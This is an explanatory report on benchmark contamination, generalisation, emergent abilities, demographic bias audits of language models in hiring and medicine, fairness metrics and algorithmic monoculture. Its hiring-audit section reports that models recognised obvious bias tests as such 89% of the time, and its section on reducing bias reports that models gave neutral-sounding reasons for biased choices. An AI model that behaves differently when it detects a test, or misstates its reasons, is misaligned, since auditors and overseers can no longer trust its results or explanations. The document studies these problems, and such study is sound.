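In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported on four open-weight models that had been pretrained but not turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test with their answers, and copied a spelling mistake. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their official solutions. When the researchers gave no credit for any leaked question, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. These drops are upper limits on how much the leaks the researchers found had inflated the scores, since a model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

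Measuring the effect itself requires controlling what the model sees. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that the model could not work out. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their scores on the same tasks. Seeing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks.

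Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, got a different result with longer answers. They trained small models, with up to 344 million weights, on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a set of competition maths problems. Scores barely changed with up to 10 copies and rose sharply at around 100. The entire gain disappeared when they changed the problems' wording or numbers. These models had memorised whole solutions, whereas Singh's had learned a single fact that was still useful in a reworded task.

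Reworded copies of test problems are common in real training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could check this because Olmo 3 is fully open. In its training data, they found at least one equivalent problem for every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the harder CodeForces problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. They also found nearly half of a logic test word for word in Olmo's reinforcement-learning data, an error its developers have since fixed.

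The team then fine-tuned three models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no reworded copies in that data. In further experiments, the models gained little on related tests, so they had mostly got better at one style of question. The experiment shows what contamination at a realistic rate can do, but it doesn't imply that Olmo's published MuSR score is wrong, because the team had found no copies of MuSR in Olmo's own data.

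No standard correction works for every score. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that the same overlap with the training data affects models differently and doesn't always change their ranking. It also notes that a recently published test isn't necessarily free of overlap.

### When varied training leads to wider ability

Models may still be able to work outside the range of their training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models and simple mathematics in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each task was a hidden rule, *y* = *w* · *x*, that multiplied ten numbers by ten fixed multipliers and added the results. The prompt gave the model about 50 examples, and the model had to predict the last *y*, so this was a few-shot test.

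The multipliers in *w* form an arrow of length 1, so every rule corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. Each model was trained only on directions within a certain angle of a chosen one, then tested on all directions. Models trained on angles up to about 105° did well only on rules like those in their training. From about 120°, they did well on all rules, including those pointing almost directly away from the centre of their training range. With random noise in the examples, the threshold was about 135°.

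Past the threshold, the models behaved more like least squares, the standard method for fitting any linear rule. A method tuned perfectly to the training range would instead have chosen the nearest rule inside that range and given wrong answers outside it. The number of different rules also mattered, because models trained on too few memorised them and failed even on new rules within the range.

The threshold is high, though, because directions within 120° of a given one make up about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions. The models had therefore trained on most of the space before they could handle the rest. Every task was also a linear rule, so this tested the models on unfamiliar examples but not on a new kind of task.

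Some roboticists hope that variety will have a similar effect on robots. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, argue that recording more data with the same few teams mostly repeats familiar situations, while each independent contributor brings new homes, objects and problems. They propose collecting data from many developers who use the same cheap robot, and comparing robots trained on data from more and less varied contributors. They have not yet run this comparison, and they are building the robot they recommend.

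### Proofs of open problems

Recall cannot explain some of the results of 2026, because they were proofs nobody had found before and so could not have been in any training data. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard puzzles. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the release included a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing.

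A model can therefore go well beyond its training data when the answer follows from information it has already learned. This is compatible with the findings on rare concepts, because nobody can deduce what a wormsnake looks like or the arbitrary facts in Singh's tasks. A model must either have been trained on this information or be given it in the prompt.

The proofs are weaker evidence about what ordinary users can expect. Proving theorems is a familiar kind of task, and developers train models heavily on mathematics. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that Physical Superintelligence's system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. A program can also check a formal proof. The publisher, by contrast, gets a translation in seconds from a public model and has no program to check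 it.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists many tasks, including three-digit addition, on which models scored close to zero or chance up to a certain scale and then improved sharply.

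Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and only a perfect answer earns a mark, its chance of a mark on a ten-token answer is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect ten-token answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
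| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in the left column looks like a sudden new ability in the right one. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved gradually.

Later results support parts of both positions. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2026 contamination experiment illustrates the scoring effect. A single copy of the test made its solutions much easier for the models to predict, long before their scores moved. But Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the pretraining penalty falls below a certain level, even with partial credit. Goddard and colleagues also measured errors on a continuous scale, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the threshold they found. However, their threshold concerned the variety of the training tasks, not the size of the model.

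It makes little difference to oversight who is right, because a gradual improvement can still make a model useful or dangerous quite suddenly. For example, a program that is 90% correct may not run at all. Developers can often forecast a larger model's average prediction penalty from smaller models, but they can't tell from that number which tasks the model will be able to do. To find out, they have to test the finished model with several kinds of prompt and with questions that have never been online. OpenAI has experts write private tasks for its GDPval test, which it says takes a lot of resources. The publisher can do something similar with fewer resources by comparing the model's output with its staff's unpublished translations.

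## How bias gets into the models and how it is measured

A foundation model is biased if it systematically treats some groups of people differently or works less well for them. An employer that uses a model to screen job applications, for example, needs to know whether the model treats equally good applicants alike. Much of the bias comes from the pretraining text, but the developer's later training and the employer's prompt can add to it, hide it or reduce it.

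### From web text to a hiring decision

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, including their prejudices. In *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, the psychologists Hauser and Schwarz (2022) cite earlier studies of large collections of ordinary text, which found that African American names occur near negative words more often than European American names do, and that words for women occur near words about family more often than words for men do. Learning these patterns improves a model's predictions, just as learning grammar does.

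A very large dataset can still leave many people out. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, pointed out that GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can narrow the data further. Google's C4 dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and a filter like this also removes pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other.

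After pretraining, developers train the model to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters mark down openly racist ones. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, argue that filters and raters mostly remove the kinds of racism people recognise. Subtler associations, such as one between a dialect and low intelligence, remain because nobody checks for them. A company can also put bias back by fine-tuning the model on its recruiters' past decisions.

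The prompt also affects how much bias a model shows. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several models screen résumés and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, race and sex made little difference. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The weights were the same in both cases, so testing only the simple prompt would have missed the bias.

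### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test

Suppose a bank uses a program to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The program has only one task, and the bank knows who applied and later learns which borrowers repaid. An auditor can use the bank's records to compare approvals and mistakes across groups of applicants.

A foundation model has no fixed task, so an employer might ask it for a yes or no, a ranking, a salary or a summary. A fair result on one of these doesn't guarantee a fair result on the others. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words. Five mostly older models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. The jobs they listed as suitable differed much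 less by gender, with a slight tilt towards management for men.

Part of the salary gap came from the descriptive words, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When Keita and colleagues used the same words in both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

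Averages can also hide differences. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the candidate's name had little effect on the facts in a summary, but it did affect the evaluative language, mainly in unusually warm or cool descriptions. These differences can cancel out in a group's average and still determine whether a particular person gets an interview.

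Foundation models also have no fixed population on which to measure bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and health insurance. A test that compares typically Black and White American names would be of little use to a Chinese hospital. And for many uses, nobody learns the right answer. An employer, for example, doesn't find out how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

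### The demographic parity gap and the name-swap test

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in how often a model gives the favourable outcome:

gap = *P*(shortlisted | group A) − *P*(shortlisted | group B)

If the employer's model shortlists 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B, the rates are 50% and 40%. The gap is 10 percentage points, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.8. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted guidelines under which a ratio below 0.8 was a sign of possible discrimination, so this employer would be exactly at that threshold. It helps to report both the gap and the ratio, because rates of 12% and 2% also differ by 10 points but have a ratio of only 0.17.

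A gap between groups of real applicants isn't enough to identify its cause, since the groups may differ in experience or in the jobs they apply for. A name-swap test removes these differences. The tester gives the model two copies of an application that are identical except for the applicant's name, which is associated with a different group in each copy. Economists have long tested human employers in the same way, by sending them fictitious applications.

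In most pairs, both copies get the same answer. The gap comes entirely from the others. If the model accepts only the White-named copy in *b* pairs and only the Black-named copy in *c* pairs, out of *N* pairs in total, then

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *N*

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The model accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Detecting an effect this small takes thousands of pairs. Names are also imperfect signals of race, because they can suggest class or education too.

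### What recent hiring audits found

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by a margin similar to those researchers have found among large American employers. Gao and colleagues also tested 13 models released in 2024 or later. Nine of these favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training reversed the bias, but they had no access to that training and tested only one model from 2023.

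Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference in any of the 36 planned tests. In hiring, Black-named applicants were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this could have been chance. The hiring rankings were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending and triage rankings were not.

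The order of the list affected the rankings at least as much as race appeared to. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places on average. When asked what an obvious test was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the candidates also differed in quality, which made the test's purpose much less obvious.

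These results are compatible with the gaps of up to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and newer models, whereas the largest gaps appeared with detailed company information and strict selection. An employer that uses its own long prompt would have to test that prompt.

### Dialect and hidden associations

A person's way of writing can indicate race as clearly as a name. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, up to GPT-4, with tweets in African American English (a dialect with its own consistent grammar) and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". They put each tweet into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "intelligent"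 and "lazy".

The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In made-up trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants described as guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Real courts don't decide cases this way, so these figures measure the strength of an association and can't predict real sentences.

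When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, described them much more positively than GPT-3 did. The average favourability of the words used rose from −0.2 to 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2, but it stayed at about −1 for speakers of African American English.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found the same contrast in 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Giving the person in a short biography a Black-associated name made the models 3 percentage points more likely, on average, to call them hireable. Rewriting a person's self-introduction in African American English made the models about 30 points less likely to do so. Each effect had the same direction in all 19 models. The dialect result is based on only 15 pairs of introductions. Törnberg made these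 by applying a list of dialect features, and real writers may use fewer of these features at once.

Törnberg thinks developers have corrected the bias people test for most often, name bias in hiring, and left other biases in place. The biographies support this. People with Black names were rated more hireable, but 18 of the 19 models also rated them less self-disciplined. An employer could run a name-swap test, find no penalty, and still turn people away for how they write.

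Models can show more dialect bias when they compare people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets, each written in two dialects, for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between the dialects grew when a model received both versions together, as it would when ranking applicants, and grew again when the prompt named the dialects.

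Psychologists have a similar problem with people who sincerely say they aren't prejudiced. They often use the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly someone pairs groups with words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted it for models in a study that a scientific journal, *PNAS*, published in 2025. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two names or groups after each. The score is

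bias = (share of group A's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one test, GPT-4 put "girl" after seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven, five of them in science and maths. This gave a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

GPT-4 did well on ordinary bias tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to tell which person had done something, it correctly said so 98% of the time. But all eight models Bai and colleagues studied, including GPT-4, had stereotyped associations on average. When asked which of two job candidates should apply for which job, GPT-4 tended to recommend the executive post to the White candidate and the secretarial post to the Black one. These results may look so different from those of name-swap tests because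 the model had to give each person a different job, whereas in a name-swap test it can accept both.

### Medical audits

Medical audits keep the symptoms the same and change the description of the patient. The largest is a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

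Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, made a GPT-5 chat model choose between two patients 30,618 times. The patients competed for a limited resource, such as an early appointment at a specialist clinic, and the prompt said that both had the same need and would benefit equally. A Black patient's chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical White patient was 16 percentage points above 50%, and an Indigenous patient's was 31 points above. People in high-status jobs lost about 20 points against service workers. The model also chose the patient presented first 77% of the time, and Gandhi and Balas adjusted for this. Because the model had to choose one patient, small preferences may have looked large.

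Other audits found little or no bias. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays by three models. Adding the patient's race or sex to the prompt changed some recommendations, but the largest effect was less than 6% of one step on the rating scale.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) gives only weak evidence for its conclusion that three models were biased in diagnosing 286 published cases. Ten of its 216 comparisons by race were significant at the 5% level, without correction for the number of comparisons. About 11 would be expected by chance if race made no difference.

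### Unequal quality across languages

A model can also fail people by working badly in their language. Models have less to learn from in languages with little digital text, which researchers call low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by having them translate text through a series of languages and back. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 93.0 out of 100 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The runner-up on low-resource languages, the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, scored 64.4 on them.

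The gap was smaller for a newer Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages on *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages. Small open-weight models did far worse. In low-resource languages, the best models had a translation error score of 3.5, compared with 14.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6 for Qwen2.5 7B. Those two are older and much smaller, so openness isn't necessarily the cause, but people without expensive hardware can run models like these.

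*LoWAgent* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and found that they also did worse in other languages than in English. For most models, the largest drop was in Amharic, which tens of millions of people in Ethiopia speak.

Models have quickly become better at translating low-resource languages. *M-GATE* (2026) compared models by release date and found that average translation scores had risen from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. The best recent models reached about 0.74 on low-resource languages.

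Models also treat dialects of English unevenly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the start of a text in African American English. For all six, a standard English continuation was easier to predict than one in the dialect. A writing assistant with this tendency may change a user's voice without being asked.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" critique

Bender and colleagues made several of these criticisms before chatbots were in wide use. They warned that web text over-represents dominant viewpoints and contains biases that could harm marginalised people. They also warned of "documentation debt", which developers build up by collecting more data than they can describe. They recommended considering environmental impact and financial cost first, choosing and documenting data carefully, and looking for alternatives to ever larger models. In *Stochastic Parrots*,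 Bender (2026) recalls that Google turned the paper into a huge news story by firing her co-authors.

Evidence since then supports the warnings about data. The dialect studies found prejudices that later training had not removed, and Mozilla's check found that even open releases rarely come with a full account of their training data.

The evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models expressed less open prejudice but more dialect prejudice. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports association scores of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o, compared with 0.22 for a very small Qwen model. However, newer models are much better at low-resource languages, and developers mostly ignored the advice to look beyond scale.

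The most disputed claim is the one in the title, where Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges accepts many of the paper's ethical concerns but argues that this claim is either irrelevant or wrong. If it means that models can only recombine phrases they have seen, the proofs of 2026 refute it. Whether a model refers to anything in the world is partly a question about what meaning is, which a proof can't settle, but the concerns about bias don't depend on the answer.

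### What reduces bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier researchers found that this worked in simple tests, but every biased result Karvonen and Marks got with realistic prompts came from a model that had been told not to discriminate. Removing names isn't enough either. When they took out the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, models still treated candidates from historically Black colleges differently.

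Letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit social bias in some cases. Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-association test of Bai and colleagues on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

| Model | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
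| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI comparison uses two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. The test measures associations, so a model with a lower score could still make biased decisions. Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal bias, because Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased choices.

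Developers can also fine-tune a model to treat matched texts alike. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give a tweet in African American English the same scores as its standard English version. This reduced bias for some traits when the models rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when they compared two.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, that carries information about race. While the model ran, they moved each activation *v* to the midpoint, *b*, along that direction:

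*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Because *u* has length 1, *v* · *u* measures how far the activation lies along *u*. They did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1, even when a college was the only hint of race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. An employer can use this method only with a model whose weights it holds, and would have to rely on the provider for a closed model.

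### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a perfect method of control would not settle what to aim for. The employer in the earlier example shortlists 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B. It could be that 500 applicants in group A and 400 in group B can do the job, perhaps because fewer people in group B had access to training.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants on the shortlist | 400 | 320 |
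| Other applicants on the shortlist | 100 | 80 |
| Share of able applicants who are shortlisted | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the shortlist who are able | 80% | 80% |
| Share of other applicants who are shortlisted | 20% | 13% |

Able applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups, and the same share of each group's shortlist can do the job. Yet there is a demographic parity gap of 10 points, and applicants who can't do the job are more likely to be shortlisted if they belong to group A. The employer could close the parity gap by shortlisting another 100 people from group B. But then able applicants in group B would have a better chance than those in group A, or a smaller share of group B's shortlist would be able to do the job, or both.

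Better software can't remove this conflict unless it makes no mistakes at all. Let *r* be the share of a group who are able, *t* the share of able applicants who are shortlisted, and *v* the share of the shortlist who are able. The share of other applicants who are shortlisted is then

*f* = *t* × [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*]

If a screener shortlists some unqualified applicants, and its true positive rate and precision are the same for two groups with different shares of qualified applicants, its false positive rate must differ between them. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). The parity gap would remain even if the screener made no mistakes, because it would shortlist only the qualified applicants, who make up 50% of group A and 40% of group B.

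The employer's model could also pass a name-swap test perfectly and still produce the 10-point gap, since that test compares applications that differ only in the name. If the employer closed the gap by giving group B's names a bonus, the model would fail the test.

Gandhi and Balas faced a similar choice in judging GPT-5. Their standard was that race and status should make no difference between patients with equal need. They acknowledge that other ethical views might support some of the model's preferences, for example to make up for unequal access to care. They object that the model applied these preferences without disclosure, so no hospital or patient could agree to them.

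## What happens when many decisions rest on the same model

A flaw in a base model can spread to every product built on it, so a job applicant may face the same flaw at several employers, even if those employers bought their screening tools from different companies. The applicant has no way of knowing that the decisions share a cause.

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or similar ones. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that this is common partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies used hiring software from one vendor, HireVue.

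### Measuring shared failures

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and every applicant applies to all three. If the employers make their mistakes independently, 0.8% of suitable applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) are rejected by all three. If they use one model that gives identical results, the share is 20%.

| Wrong rejections per applicant | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
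|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 80% |
| One | 38.4% | 0% |
| Two | 9.6% | 0% |
| Three | 0.8% | 20% |

The average is 0.6 wrong rejections per applicant in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference from its own error rate.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this effect, which they call outcome homogenisation:

*H* = (share of people whom every decision-maker fails) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

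Here *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the failure rates of the *k* decision-makers, so the denominator is the share of people who would be shut out if failures were independent. In the example, *H* is 0.20 / 0.008, or 25. A value of 1 means that shared failures are as common as expected by chance. The highest possible value depends on the error rate. For three identical systems that each fail 5% of people, *H* is 400, although only 5% of people are shut out, compared with 20% in the example. Reporting the share of people shut out alongside *H* is therefore helpful.

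The team then tested whether systems with shared parts have a higher *H*. On German credit records and US census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, though error rates were almost identical. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. On celebrity photos, classifiers built on CLIP had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch. With both CLIP and a language model, failures overlapped more when the team trained only a small classifier on top of the unchanged shared weights than when it fine-tuned all the weights.

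In the census data, *H* was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals. An audit that compares only group averages could miss people whom every system fails.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

A shared algorithm can also harm the employers who use it, even if it is more accurate than what they used before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple market in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can observe that value. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's. The two recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it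 gives both firms the same ranking.

The proof needs two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The other is that the firm hiring second gets a better candidate if the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

Consider the firm that hires second when its rival has used the algorithm. If it uses the algorithm too, it gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiter may have a different first choice, who is still available. If the recruiter and the algorithm were equally accurate, the average gain from using the recruiter would be

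gain = *P*(the rankings disagree about the best candidate) × (average value of first choice − average value of second choice, when they disagree)

The first condition makes this gain positive. If the algorithm's extra accuracy exactly cancels the advantage of a separate opinion, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method. But a firm using its own recruiter does better if its rival also uses one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms are therefore better off if both use recruiters than if both use the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, and both will make worse hires on average than if both had used recruiters.

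"Welfare" in this theorem means the total value of the people hired, so the firms are worse off, and the result doesn't show whether applicants gain or lose. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would still be better for both firms. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that the harm is limited when firms can choose their method freely, because the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach.

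Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied a market with many firms. Firms that shared an algorithm selected worse candidates than firms that used separate ones, as long as very large errors were rare. But sharing an algorithm matched more applicants with their first choice of employer, because anyone who got one offer got offers from every firm and could pick.

### Correlated errors across models

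Using different models may not spare employers these problems, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
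|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models should agree on them more often than random choice would predict. Agreement was also higher among models from the same company or with the same architecture, and among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection. Shared errors also distort testing when one model grades another, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

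Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. The employers all had the same job description, though, so the models may have agreed partly because some applicants were better suited to the job.

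Correlation reduces the value of asking several models. If *N* forecasters make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this is unavoidable, since any sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The models had probably also seen some of the answers in training. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also treats a difference in developer or architecture as weak evidence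 that two models will fail independently.

### Evidence from hiring

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open-weight models from ten developers, before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The models repeatedly chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The pretrained models excluded 5.6%, and the assistants excluded 17.3%.

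Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, which is what employers want. But the assistants also shared a bias against older people. They excluded 20.1% of candidates aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied hiring recommendations from the vendor pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on online games. The software does not use foundation models, but the data cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% for all ten, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions before their risk of being rejected for all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell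 how many of these rejections were mistakes.

### Similarity of generated text

Models can also give similar responses when a request has no correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity, the measure CLIP uses.

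For 79% of model-request combinations, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of responses compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. When they compared responses that used different ideas to answer the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was still about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The responses therefore do converge, but less than the comparison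 with unrelated requests suggests.

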